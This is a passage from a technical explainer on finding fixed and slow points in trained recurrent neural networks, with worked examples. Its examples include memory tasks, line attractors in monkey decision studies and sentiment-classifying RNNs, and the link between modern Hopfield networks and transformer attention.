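If the neuron starts at 0.1, it climbs to the attractor at 0.957, but an optimiser that goes downhill on q from 0.1 reaches the unstable fixed point at 0. This is because q rises from zero at that point to a peak at about 0.44, then falls back to zero at 0.957. From 0.6, the optimiser would reach the attractor.

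Because the result depends on the starting state, the search has to begin from many states. Sussillo and Barak pick them at random from trajectories that the network follows while doing its task, which makes the points they find more likely to matter for the task. When the optimiser stops, the state counts as a fixed point if q is about as small as the numerical tolerance, which was 10⁻³⁰ in two of their three examples. If the optimiser is stuck at a local minimum where q is larger, the state is a kind of slow point they call a ghost. They also collect slow points more generally by stopping the optimiser as soon as q falls below a chosen cut-off.

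The last step is to compute the Jacobian at each point. In continuous time it describes how velocity changes with the state, so for the network above its entry in row i and column j is Wᵢⱼ(1 − tanh²xⱼ), with 1 subtracted on the diagonal. A deviation along an eigenvector shrinks if the real part of the eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive, so the borderline is now a real part of 0 instead of a magnitude of 1.

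Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the origin, the rows of the Jacobian are (0, 1) and (½, −1), and its eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37. The origin is therefore a saddle, which repels along the direction (1, 0.37) and attracts along (1, −1.37). At each of the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these are attractors. This is enough to sketch how the system ends up in one of two states without running it.

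### Why slow points count

A trained network rarely needs a perfect fixed point, and in a noisy network a very slow point might be impossible to distinguish from one. The Jacobian is also informative at such a state. At a small deviation d from any point x*, the velocity is

F(x* + d) ≈ F(x*) + Jd

plus terms that grow with the square of d. The Jacobian J describes the motion well if Jd is larger than both F(x*) and the squared terms. At a fixed point F(x*) is zero, so any small enough deviation qualifies. At a slow point the deviation must be neither too small nor too large, and the approximation holds in a ring-shaped region around the point.

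Slow points can also direct traffic. Take the system

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁² − ¼ − a
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

When a is −0.3, the system has a saddle and an attractor. As a increases, they move toward each other, and at a = 0 they merge and disappear. At a = 0.3 there is no fixed point, but q still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where trajectories from a wide area converge on a common path and slow down. A search that accepted only exact fixed points would find nothing at this value of a.

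### Three bits of memory

The first full example is a 3-bit flip-flop, named after the electronic circuit that stores a bit. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero, with short pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each output has to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network must be able to hold any of 2³ = 8 memories.

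Sussillo and Barak used a network of 1,000 randomly connected neurons, with its three outputs fed back into it. The training algorithm, FORCE, changed only the weights from the neurons to the outputs. Because of the feedback, this was enough to change the dynamics of the whole network.

They then started the optimiser from 600 states taken from the transitions between memories, with the input set to zero. It found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Two have four unstable directions each and no obvious function. The other 16 are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. Trajectories that start close to such a saddle, on opposite sides of it, end at different memories.

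If we picture the eight memories as the corners of a cube, a pulse that changes one bit moves the state along an edge. Sussillo and Barak followed the change from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and varied the height of the pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. The pulse pushes the state away from its attractor, and when the pulse ends, the state relaxes. As the pulses became higher, the trajectories passed closer to the saddle, until the state went past it and fell to the new memory. The single neuron with an input crossed its boundary in the same way.

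The flip-flop network is a clear example of computing by attractors that were learned in training. Between pulses it applies the same update rule without input, and it holds each bit by settling to an attractor. Training also produced redundant saddles. A cube has 12 edges, but the network has 16 saddles, with more than one between some pairs of memories. Sussillo and Barak point out that networks designed to store eight patterns have no such redundant saddles.

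A plot of the three directions in which the activity varies most shows the eight memories well, but it can easily miss how the pulses switch the network between them, because the pulses push the state in other directions. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, found the same in networks with a 2-bit version of the task. The activity stayed in a few dimensions most of the time and briefly used additional ones to switch between stable states. They warn against simply discarding directions with little variance, since such directions can matter, as they did in the model of the mouse motor cortex. Their method draws the network as a graph, with stable states as nodes and possible switches as arrows, and estimates how large a push each switch requires. The graph also helps to explain the network's mistakes.

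### A sine wave and a moving average

In the flip-flop, the state spends most of its time at or near a fixed point. The second example tests whether the method helps when the state is never near one. A network of 200 neurons receives a constant input that specifies one of 51 frequencies, and has to produce a sine wave of that frequency. Training changed all the weights this time. The frequencies ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, so one full wave takes between about 10 and 63 units.

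Sussillo and Barak held the input at each of its 51 values in turn and searched again. For every value they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state travels around. For the four slowest waves they found a second fixed point outside the loop and set it aside. Each central point has 198 stable directions and two unstable ones, whose eigenvalues form a complex pair, so a small deviation spirals outward. The imaginary part of the pair is the speed of rotation, and it closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases.

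A fixed point that the state never visits can therefore still account for what the network does. Along all 51 trajectories, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one, so the linear approximation held surprisingly far from the fixed point. It cannot account for the size of the wave, because a linear outward spiral would grow forever. The size must come from the nonlinear part of the network.

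The third task requires graded memory. A network of 100 neurons receives one-second pulses with random values between −1 and 1, separated by 5 to 30 seconds, and has to output the average of the last two. A second input signals when a pulse is present. The network must remember two numbers at once, which an engineer might achieve with a plane attractor, a flat sheet of fixed points with one direction for each number. The trained network contains an approximate version, a two-dimensional sheet made almost entirely of slow points. At each of these points, two eigenvalues are close to zero, which lets the state stay where it is on the sheet, and activity along the other 98 directions decays quickly.

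The search also found two points that Sussillo and Barak treat as true fixed points because their values of q are so small. One is stable along the sheet and the other is a saddle. To see the effect of these points, Sussillo and Barak had to run the network for 1,000 seconds, during which the state slid slowly along the sheet. The sliding hardly matters on the timescale of the task. At a slow point with a q of 10⁻¹⁰, the state moves at about 0.000014 per second, or 0.0004 in half a minute.

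Sussillo and Barak also tested whether the slow points are enough to reproduce the computation. After each input pulse, they replaced the network with a series of linear systems, each using the Jacobian of the slow point closest to the current state. When a new value arrives, the network has to store it and move the previous value into second place. The linear version matched the network well in storing the new value, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, and less well in moving the previous one, with 0.074. For values between −1 and 1, these are typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27. They still ran the full network during the pulse, so the test covers only what happens afterwards.

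To see how precisely the weights have to be tuned, Sussillo and Barak added random noise to them. At a noise level of 0.006, the sheet stayed in about the same place, but its points became faster and the output drifted visibly. The mean squared error rose from about 10⁻⁷ to a little under 0.01, so the memory became much less accurate but did not fail completely.

### What the search can miss

All three tasks were deliberately simple, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would work on harder ones. Even in a small network, nothing guarantees that the optimiser finds every fixed point. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, search instead by tracing a curve through all the states whose velocity points along one chosen line, in either direction. Fixed points lie on this curve because their velocity is zero. In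 one network of 64 neurons, this search found 694 fixed points that an existing solver missed, while the solver found 476 that this search missed. Failing to find a fixed point is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't have it.

Fixed points can be computed exactly in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which neurons are positive, the network is linear, and solving one matrix equation gives its fixed point. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) uses this in an algorithm called SCYFI. The algorithm starts with a guess about which neurons are positive, solves the equation, and checks whether the signs of the solution match the guess. If they don't, it uses those signs as the next guess. With 20 such neurons there are about a million combinations.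 In tests SCYFI needed to try surprisingly few of them, but the paper proves fast convergence only under special conditions.

SCYFI also finds cycles, which a search for low speed misses because the state on a cycle never slows to a stop. In a network trained to imitate the voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron, the spiking was a stable cycle of 39 states.

For most other networks, researchers still minimise q, and software has made this routine. In 2018, Matthew Golub and Sussillo published FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that does the search and computes the Jacobians. It was written for the neural-network library TensorFlow, and Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page now lists PyTorch as well. The canns package has a similar tool for JAX, another such library, with a default cut-off for q of 10⁻¹².

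Even with convenient software, users have to choose a cut-off for what counts as a fixed point and the states from which to start searching. *JEDI* (2026), which infers neural dynamics from recordings, uses a modified FixedPointFinder with a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁵ for a trained network and one a million times larger, 10⁻⁹, for recordings from motor cortex. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts each search from the average activity during a rhythm and five slightly disturbed copies of it. This is a reasonable way to look for a fixed point close to known activity, but it leaves most of the state space unexplored.

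The search for fixed points also requires choosing an input to hold constant. Sussillo and Barak set it to zero for the two tasks with short pulses, because they wanted to know what the network does between pulses. They kept the constant input of the sine-wave network, because its fixed points do not exist without it. They left inputs that keep changing for later work. One option is to freeze the input at each moment and search again, as *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* does for the Continuous Thought Machine. At any one tick, searches from random states and from states that belonged to other images all arrived at the same fixed point, so the network has a single basin at that tick, unlike the flip-flop network, which has several. But when the network runs normally, each of these inputs lasts for only one step.

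### Errors away from the points

Even a complete list of fixed points describes the dynamics only near each of them. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the true dynamics close to a fixed point behave qualitatively like the linear approximation, provided that no eigenvalue is exactly on the borderline between growth and decay. Line and plane attractors have borderline eigenvalues by definition, so the theorem does not cover them. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, say that this has not caused major trouble in practice. They are more concerned that the standard method does not specify which fixed point to use when the state is between several, and that small errors build up when the linear approximation runs for many steps. In their comparison, they had to reset the approximation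 to the network's true state at every step because it otherwise diverged.

Fixed points also do not show where one basin ends and the next begins. Knowing the two attractors and the saddle between them does not tell us whether a push in some arbitrary direction will change the outcome. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a second neural network to compute a function ψ(x) that is zero exactly on the boundary. The idea is to require that ψ grow exponentially along every trajectory:

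dψ/dt = λψ, with λ > 0

A state on the boundary never reaches an attractor, and ψ can stay at zero there. Everywhere else, the magnitude of ψ grows without limit as the state approaches an attractor. For the one-variable system dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at 1 and −1, ψ is x/√|1 − x²|, which is zero only at the boundary x = 0.

In a network of 64 neurons with a 1-bit flip-flop task, Dabholkar and Barak drew random curves from one attractor to the other and ran the network from 100 points on each curve to see where the outcome changed. The zeros of ψ agreed well with these crossings. They also used ψ to find a push that reached the boundary and was smaller than the one needed straight toward the other attractor. They don't guarantee the method's accuracy, and it requires the system's equations, so it cannot yet work from brain recordings alone. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based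 RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) constructs the boundary directly for ReLU networks. The method starts at a saddle, where the stable directions of the Jacobian form the boundary, and extends the boundary backwards in time from one linear region to the next.

Smith and colleagues dealt with accumulating errors by training the recurrent network together with a linear approximation of it and a small helper network. At each step, the helper uses the current state to output a point around which to linearise. The training penalises the helper if this point is not nearly fixed, and penalises the linear system if its states differ from those of the recurrent network. The resulting *Jacobian switching linear dynamical system* provides a fixed or slow point for every state, so no separate search is needed. On a 3-bit memory task with 100 units, the linear system ran through whole trials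 without resets and still had a much smaller error than the standard method, which was constantly reset.

The joint training brought this improvement but also changed the network it was supposed to explain. A network trained the usual way had stable points at the corners and saddles between them, as in Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop. After joint training, the eight corner points were only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues very close to the stability boundary, and the saddles were gone. The same thing happened when Smith and colleagues started the joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network. Instead of using a saddle to flip a bit, the new network relies on its Jacobian at each corner, which passes on the pulses that should change a bit and filters out the others.

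This qualifies the finding, reported by Al Mubasher and Awad, that networks trained on the same task end up with the same arrangement of fixed points even though their weights differ. The arrangement apparently depends on the training objective as well as the task. Joint training may therefore describe a different solution from the one used by the existing network we want to understand. However, on a second task, which required the network to add up evidence over time, Smith and colleagues found nearly the same fixed points with and without joint training.

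## Adding up evidence along a line: choices and film reviews

Many decisions depend on a series of small pieces of evidence. Someone reading a film review, for example, forms an overall impression from one favourable or unfavourable word after another. A network that does this must keep a running total, and trained networks often keep it on a line attractor.

### How a line holds a total

Take the earlier example of a line attractor, in which x stays where it is and y halves at every step, and add an input with one part along the line, a, and another across it, b:

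x' = x + a
y' = 0.5y + b

The line is y = 0. If a is 1, 1, −1 and 1 on four successive steps, x ends up 2 higher than it started, whatever the values of b. Soon the only trace of the inputs left in the state is this sum, so their order can't be recovered.

A trained network rarely has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line. At 0.99, evidence from 100 steps ago counts only 37% as much as the newest. An input of 1 on each of 100 steps adds up to about 63 instead of 100, and the total never reaches 100 however long the input continues. At 1.01 the opposite happens. The oldest evidence counts most, and the total runs away. Researchers usually express the leak as a time constant,

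τ = 1/|ln λ|

where λ is the eigenvalue and τ is the number of steps in which a value shrinks to 37%. This is about 100 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999.

### Which evidence to add

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used line attractors to explain how a brain might add up one kind of evidence while ignoring another. They trained two macaques, A and F, to watch a field of dots for three quarters of a second. On each trial, the dots had a prevalent direction, left or right, and a prevalent colour, red or green. The researchers varied the strength of the motion, by changing the share of dots that moved together, and the strength of the colour. The shape and colour of the point the monkey fixed its gaze on indicated whether to judge motion or colour. The monkey then answered by looking at one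 of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers in the two contexts. The irrelevant feature had only a weak effect on the monkeys' choices.

The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in eye movements. They analysed 388 signals from single neurons and 1,014 from small groups of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. Most of these signals were recorded in different sessions, so the trajectories are averages over many trials rather than the path of activity on any one trial.

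As the monkey watched, the activity moved along one direction, the choice axis, toward one of two ends. Motion and colour also pushed it sideways, each in its own direction, whether or not that feature was relevant to the choice. In monkey A, strong motion in the colour context pushed the activity further along the motion direction than medium motion did in the motion context. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the choice, while the medium motion had a large one. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. The motion results were similar in monkey F, but its colour signal was so similar to its choice signal that filtering remained a possible explanation for colour.

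To find another explanation, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals, along with two inputs that indicated the context, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. They then searched for its fixed points with the sensory inputs switched off. In each context, they found a line of nearly fixed points with an attractor at each end, one for each choice. The two lines lie in different parts of the state space and never exist at the same time, because each requires a different context input and only one of those inputs is on at a time.

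It would be natural to guess that only the relevant input pushes the state along the line. In fact both inputs do, in both contexts. The difference arises afterwards, as the state relaxes back to the line. Two variables are enough to reproduce this. In the motion context, let

x' = x + 0.5y
y' = 0.5y

so that the line is again y = 0. Suppose a brief pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a pulse of colour moves it to (1, −1). Both pulses raise x by 1 at first. After the motion pulse, x continues through 1.5 and 1.75 toward 2. After the colour pulse, it falls through 0.5 and 0.25 toward 0, so the colour evidence leaves no trace. If the colour context changes the rule for x to x' = x − 0.5y, the results swap.

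The lasting change in x is a weighted sum of the two parts of the input,

s·i = s₁i₁ + s₂i₂

where i is the input and s is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. Mante and colleagues call s the *selection vector*. It is the left eigenvector of the Jacobian for the eigenvalue 1, while the direction of the line is the right eigenvector. The two coincide if the Jacobian is symmetric, but in this network they differ. All along both lines, the selection vector is aligned with the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one. The context can change it because the context input moves the state to a region where the neurons respond with different slopes, which changes the Jacobian.

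A linear model built from the line and the selection vector closely reproduced the full network's response to brief pulses. The line was less essential than the selection vector. A network trained without internal noise and only on strong evidence didn't have to add up evidence for long, and it developed a saddle between two attractors instead of a line. Another version, trained to reach a decision quickly, had slow points that drifted toward a single attractor. Both versions selected the relevant input the same way the original did.

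### Other explanations of the monkeys' choices

Later work casts doubt on whether the cortex uses the network's method. An input adds s·i to the total, so the context can change the result by changing either the selection vector s or the input i as it arrives. In the two-variable example, s could stay at (1, 1) while the colour context changed the motion input from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The pulse would be as large as before but would still add nothing to the total.

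Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys doing such a task. Two models performed equally well, one with recurrent dynamics that change with the context and one that relies on subtle changes to the inputs. Mante's later work therefore leaves open the question that the 2013 study seemed to answer.

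*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* makes the objection more general. Under assumptions that data from monkeys and rats support, it proves that every network performing the task uses some combination of three solutions: the input changes along the line, the input changes across it, or the selection vector changes. Existing recordings were compatible with any combination, so individuals might differ. The researchers then trained many rats on a task of this kind. The rats all performed well, but their behaviour and neural activity varied a great deal, and the two were linked as the theory predicts. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* uses networks with deliberately simple connections to study what evidence could distinguish the solutions.

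A line also doesn't fully describe the activity. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that evidence first accumulates linearly and the activity then rotates. A line attractor fits the early phase better than the later one.

Further work on artificial networks has supported the line attractor. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021) made the task harder by adding a delay between the context cue and the dots, so that the network had to remember which feature counted. Their networks kept the cue in a stable state of low activity and then formed line attractors when the dots appeared. The networks could still do the task when the strength of their recurrent connections changed slightly, especially if the changes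 lasted only for the delay.

### Counting good and bad words

Classifying reviews is a similar problem with a much larger set of inputs. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained networks to read a text one word at a time and classify it as positive or negative. They used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. On each collection they trained a plain, or "vanilla", recurrent network and three kinds with gates that control how much of the old state to keep: the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN.

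In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in activity, even though the activity of single neurons in these networks looks very complicated. An untrained LSTM spread its activity over many more directions. With the input set to zero, the search for fixed points found about 500 slow points in each network. These points lay along a curve that pointed in the direction from which the network reads its answer. When the researchers started the LSTM from states it had reached while reading and gave it no further input, its activity almost stopped changing within a few steps.

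These points are relevant even though a real review never supplies a zero input, because the zero vector is very close to the average of all the word vectors. The results did not change when the researchers used that average instead.

A word like "great" pushes the state toward the positive end of the line, and a word like "bad" pushes it toward the negative end. Only part of each push lasts. The researchers calculated that part as in the monkey model, by multiplying the left eigenvector by the word's immediate effect on the state. All along the line, the result was reliably positive for favourable words, negative for unfavourable ones and near zero for neutral ones.

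In the LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end the first word would keep about 84% of its effect along the slowest direction and 17% along each of the next two. Along most other directions, a word's effect fades much sooner.

This is little more than counting. A *bag-of-words* model does it explicitly, by giving every word a fixed weight and adding up the weights, regardless of order. Its accuracy on new reviews was close to that of the recurrent networks, and on IMDB it was more accurate than all four.

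| Reviews | Bag of words | Vanilla | Update gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also approximated each step of the LSTM with a linear update, using the Jacobian at the nearest slow point. The predicted next state was off by only about 10%, but these errors build up over a whole review, and the linear version classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the approximation's poor accuracy does not show that the task needs a nonlinear network.

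The same approach works with more than two categories. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that networks which sort news articles into three topics keep their totals on a flat triangle of slow points, with one topic at each corner. A triangle has two dimensions, one fewer than the number of topics, because only the differences between the totals affect the answer. Adding the same amount to all three changes nothing. Four topics give a tetrahedron, and two give the line. For star ratings from one to five, the attractor is a plane with two dimensions instead of four, since the ratings come in an order and words that suggest four stars also tend to suggest five. Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from counts of how often each word appears in each category, without looking at the network. (Strong regularization,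 a penalty on large weights during training, can reduce the number of dimensions further.)

### "Not" and "extremely"

A sum of word weights cannot capture how "not" changes the meaning of "bad" in "not bad". The 2019 study did not explain how networks handle such phrases, although its gated networks did somewhat better than the bag of words on Yelp. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) first shuffled the words of each Yelp review. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, to near the level of the bag of words, which showed that the network had been using word order.

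They then invented a small language in which "good" is worth 1 and "bad" −1, "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. A network trained on this language also kept its total on a line. "Good" and "bad" moved the state along the line, but "not" and "extremely" moved it away from the line, to places where the next word had a different effect. A simplified version needs only a second variable, m, which is zero on the line:

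x' = x + v(1 − 2m)
m' = 0.68m

Here v is the value of the current word, and "not" sets m to 1. If "good" comes next, x falls by 1 instead of rising by 1. If a neutral word comes in between, m drops to 0.68 as the state moves back toward the line, and "good" then lowers x by only 0.36.

In the network trained on real reviews, nobody knew in advance which words would act like this, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to whatever came next. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero", which matters in "zero stars". A single plane accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the states these words produced, with negations on one side and intensifiers on the other. The average time constants in the plane's two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 words.

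This plane does not appear in a plot of the two directions in which the activity varies most. The researchers found it only because they looked for changes in the network's response to words. As in the mouse motor cortex, directions with little variance mattered.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the explanation by removing the part of the network's state in the modifier plane at every step. This disrupted the effect of modifiers but left the adding of word values intact, as the explanation predicts. They also noticed that the network starts each review in a state that acts like an intensifier, so the first words count extra. Removing the modifier part of this starting state led to 68 fewer correct answers on the test set, or 0.17%, while removing a random plane of the same size made no difference.

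They also tried to build the mechanism into a bag-of-words model by adding 400 modifier words whose influence fades with distance and by treating the beginning and end of each review specially. On Yelp, the plain bag of words scored 93.57% in this study, the extended one 95.63%, and the GRU 95.84%, so the additions recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage.

The account of the sentiment network is unusually convincing because a simple model with the proposed parts performs almost as well as the network, and removing one of those parts from the network removes the function attributed to it. The evidence from the monkeys is weaker in both respects, because two different simple models fit the recordings equally well, and the 2013 study recorded the neurons without disturbing them.

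### Whether different networks find the same solution

The line appeared in nearly all the sentiment networks, whatever their design, although a vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) made a more systematic comparison in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, the sine wave, and a version of the monkeys' task in which the network adds up one of two noisy signals. They used the same four designs and varied the networks' size, the response curve of the neurons (tanh or ReLU), the regularization and the random starting weights.

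How similar the networks looked depended on what was compared. One common measure is how well a linear transformation can align two networks' responses to the same inputs. By this measure, networks differed systematically according to their design and response curve. In one comparison, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks. A high score is therefore poor evidence that two systems compute in the same way. Neuroscientists also use this measure to compare networks with brains.

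The fixed points were much more alike. For the flip-flop, the researchers drew each network as a graph whose arrows showed the probability of moving from one fixed point to another after a small push. The graphs were very similar across designs. On the adding task, all the designs formed approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of points along them varied with the response curve. The vanilla networks held the total along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated networks spread it over many directions with eigenvalues close to 1. The method could only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so for the flip-flop the researchers discarded the networks with an unusual number, which made up less than 10%. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates the agreement.

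Individual rats can differ even if their fixed points are similar, because two networks can both keep a total on a line and still use different combinations of changes to the selection vector and to the input to control what they add to it.

### Parts that serve several tasks

A network trained on several tasks could develop separate dynamics for each or reuse some of the same attractors. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on 15 tasks that neuroscientists commonly give to animals. A "rule" input indicated the current task. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction as input, waits, and then responds in that direction, while in MemoryAnti it responds in the opposite direction.

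A direction is a point on a circle, so the network stores it on a ring of fixed points, a line attractor with its ends joined. During the wait, the ring lies at right angles to the dimensions of activity that determine the output, so the memory doesn't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the change in input rotates the ring, and the stored direction appears in the output.

The ring also exists before the network receives a direction to remember, because the inputs are the same then as during the wait, and so the fixed points are too. The state first rests at a separate fixed point in the middle of the ring, then settles on the ring after the stimulus pushes it outward. Where the state starts determines which of these attractors it settles at.

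Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks share an attractor by changing the rule input from one task's value to the other's in 20 small steps and locating the fixed points at each step. For MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring moved smoothly from its position in one task to its position in the other. Tasks that required remembering a category shared two separate attractors instead of a ring. For one pair of tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped partway through. Smooth movement is good evidence that two tasks share an attractor, but a jump does not rule it out, because the fixed point might have moved smoothly along another route between the two inputs.

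Sharing also occurred in networks nearly ten times larger and trained without noise, so it was not simply a way to save space. Similar groups of tasks emerged across all 48 training settings, with three networks trained at each. In networks whose neurons could only have positive activity, each shared part of the dynamics corresponded to a cluster of neurons. Networks with tanh neurons had similar shared parts, but these did not line up with individual neurons.

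Driscoll and colleagues tested this explanation by silencing individual clusters. Silencing the cluster that was active during delayed responses impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the network's reaction to the stimulus hardly changed, but the ring failed to rotate properly when it was time to respond. Silencing a different cluster disrupted the tasks that required an opposite response and left the fixed points for MemoryPro almost unchanged.

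They also tested whether a network could learn a new task by reusing what it had learned from others. They trained networks on other tasks, froze all the weights, and trained only the connections from a new rule input, one number for each of the 256 neurons. Networks trained on the other 14 tasks learned MemoryAnti quickly. So did networks trained on only two tasks, one that required an opposite response and one that required remembering a direction. Without earlier training on opposite responses, learning was slow and variable, and without any earlier training it was much slower or failed. The method worked less well for two tasks that depended on whether successive stimuli matched, because they needed dynamics that training on the other tasks had not produced.

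## Attention as a step of memory retrieval

The recurrent networks described so far can settle because they apply one rule repeatedly. The formula for attention in a transformer exactly matches one step of recall in a newer kind of Hopfield network. But settling depends on what happens over many steps, and an ordinary transformer, unlike the Hopfield network, applies a different layer at each step.

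### A Hopfield network for continuous states

Hopfield's 1982 network fails once it stores more than about 0.138 patterns per neuron. Apart from constants, its energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps between the state and each stored pattern. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power. If one overlap is ten times another, it counts 100 times as much when squared but 10,000 times as much when raised to the fourth power, so the closest pattern stands out more. With power n, the capacity of a network of N neurons grows as N^(n − 1). Mete Demircigil and colleagues then used an exponential function, which raised the capacity to about 2^(N/2) patterns, although the basins of attraction shrink to nothing at that limit. Researchers call this family *modern Hopfield networks*.

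The neurons in these versions were still either on or off. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, allowed the state x and the stored patterns k₁, k₂, … to be vectors of any numbers, so that the network could serve as a layer in a larger model. Apart from a constant, its energy is

E(x) = ½|x|² − (1/β) ln Σᵢ exp(β kᵢ·x)

The dot product kᵢ·x measures how well the state matches pattern i, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. The first term keeps the state from growing without limit. The update rule is

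x' = Σᵢ pᵢkᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β kᵢ·x) / Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·x)

The weights pᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns. The function that computes the weights is called softmax.

This update never raises the energy. The second term of E is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent at the current state. If we replace the term with that tangent, the energy becomes ½|x|² − x·Σᵢpᵢkᵢ plus a constant, which is lowest at the new state. The true energy there is no higher than this approximation, which equals the true energy at the current state. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy converges to its value at a stationary point, which may be a minimum or a saddle.

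They also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With β = 1 and the pattern lengths from one of their examples, the formula guarantees 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and more than a million in 64. The guarantee also depends heavily on β. At β = 1/8, it drops to 7 patterns in 64 dimensions, although the network may well store more.

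If a pattern is well separated from the others, a single update takes a nearby state almost to it, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. If no pattern is well separated, the state goes to an average of all the patterns. If a few patterns resemble each other and differ from the rest, the update has a fixed point near the average of that group, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state.

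### Two stored patterns

Suppose the network stores (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products with the state (x₁, x₂) are simply x₁ and x₂, and the new state consists of the two weights. If d is the difference between the two entries, the update becomes

d' = tanh(βd/2)

The state starts at (0.6, 0.4), where d is 0.2. With β = 10, d rises to 0.76 and then to 0.999, so the network retrieves the first pattern. The energy, without its constant, falls from −0.353 to −0.486 and then to −0.500. With β = 1, d shrinks to 0.10, then 0.05, and eventually to 0, where the state is the average of the patterns, (0.5, 0.5).

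The slope of the rule at d = 0 is β/2, so the average is stable when β is below 2, and two attractors exist only when β is above 2. At β = 4 the rule is d' = tanh(2d), the same as for the single neuron from the beginning, and the attractors are at ±0.957.

The number of attractors depends on the length of the patterns as well as on β. If the patterns are (s, 0) and (0, s), and d is again the difference between the weights, the rule is d' = tanh(βs²d/2). Patterns longer than 4 therefore give two attractors even at β = 1/8.

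### The same formula in a transformer

In attention, the query of the current token takes the place of the state x, and the keys of the tokens it attends to take the place of the stored patterns. The standard β is 1/√(number of entries in a key), or 1/8 for keys with 64 entries. With these substitutions, the softmax weights are identical to those in the memory retrieval step. The "memory" is the text the model is reading, not patterns that training stored in the weights. Training can still affect whether attention selects or averages, because it determines the lengths of the query and key vectors.

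*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) points out that the equivalence is exact only when the values, the vectors that attention averages, are the same as the keys. In a transformer they usually differ. Suppose the key (1, 0) has the value (0, 1), and the key (0, 1) has the value (1, 0). The rule becomes d' = −tanh(βd/2). A single step still looks up the right value, but when the step is repeated with β = 10, the state ends up alternating between the two patterns instead of settling at a fixed point.

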